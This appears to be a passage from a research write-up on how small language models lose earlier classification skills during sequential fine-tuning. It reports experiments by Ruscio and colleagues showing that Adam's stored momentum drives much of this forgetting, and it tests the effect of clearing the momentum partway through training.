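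Ruscio and colleagues trained three small models, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then the topic of news articles. All answers were single tokens, and the training was supervised, without preference pairs. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, and confusion fell in 16 of them.

Three Pythia runs used new answer words for the news task. By the end of these runs, each model's most likely answer was wrong for every film review. But when Ruscio and colleagues compared only the two old answers, the models ranked the right one higher in 63, 78 and 81 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models had kept some of their ability to judge reviews, though the model that scored 63 per cent had not kept much.

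DPO can lose good behaviour in a similar way. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, its loss function for a pair equals the confusion term for a set containing only the preferred and rejected responses, with no leakage term. The classification runs don't show how often this happens in preference training or in longer responses.

### Gradients from earlier steps

Part of the leakage came from the way the optimiser stores old gradients. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, doesn't follow only the gradient of the current batch. It keeps a running average, known as momentum:

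$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the current gradient. The current gradient therefore supplies only a tenth of the total weight once training is under way. Gradients from one to four updates ago supply about 31 per cent, those from five to 16 updates ago 42 per cent, and older ones 17 per cent. Adam computed these gradients for earlier versions of the model, and they may no longer suit the current one.

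Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 runs and estimated how much each part of every update changed the leakage. In every run, the stored gradients increased leakage overall and the current gradients reduced it. In one Pythia run, gradients at least five updates old added 5.2 nats, while more recent stored gradients removed 0.6 and the current ones removed 0.7. Almost all of the harmful contribution came from the news task, so clearing the momentum once, when the task changed, would not have removed it. The gradients' age may not be the cause, because the age groups also differ in total weight.

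Researchers tested the effect directly by clearing the momentum partway through training on the news task and rescaling the next update to its original size. After 32 more updates, these models had a lower loss on film reviews than models that kept their momentum in all six Adam comparisons, each averaged over several restarts. For Pythia, leakage was 0.23 nats lower and confusion 0.10 higher.

However, clearing the momentum also changed how quickly the models learned the news task. When Ruscio and colleagues compared Pythia models at equal loss on the news task, the advantage mostly disappeared. The models with cleared momentum were 0.026 nats better on film reviews at one news loss and 0.004 nats worse at a lower one.
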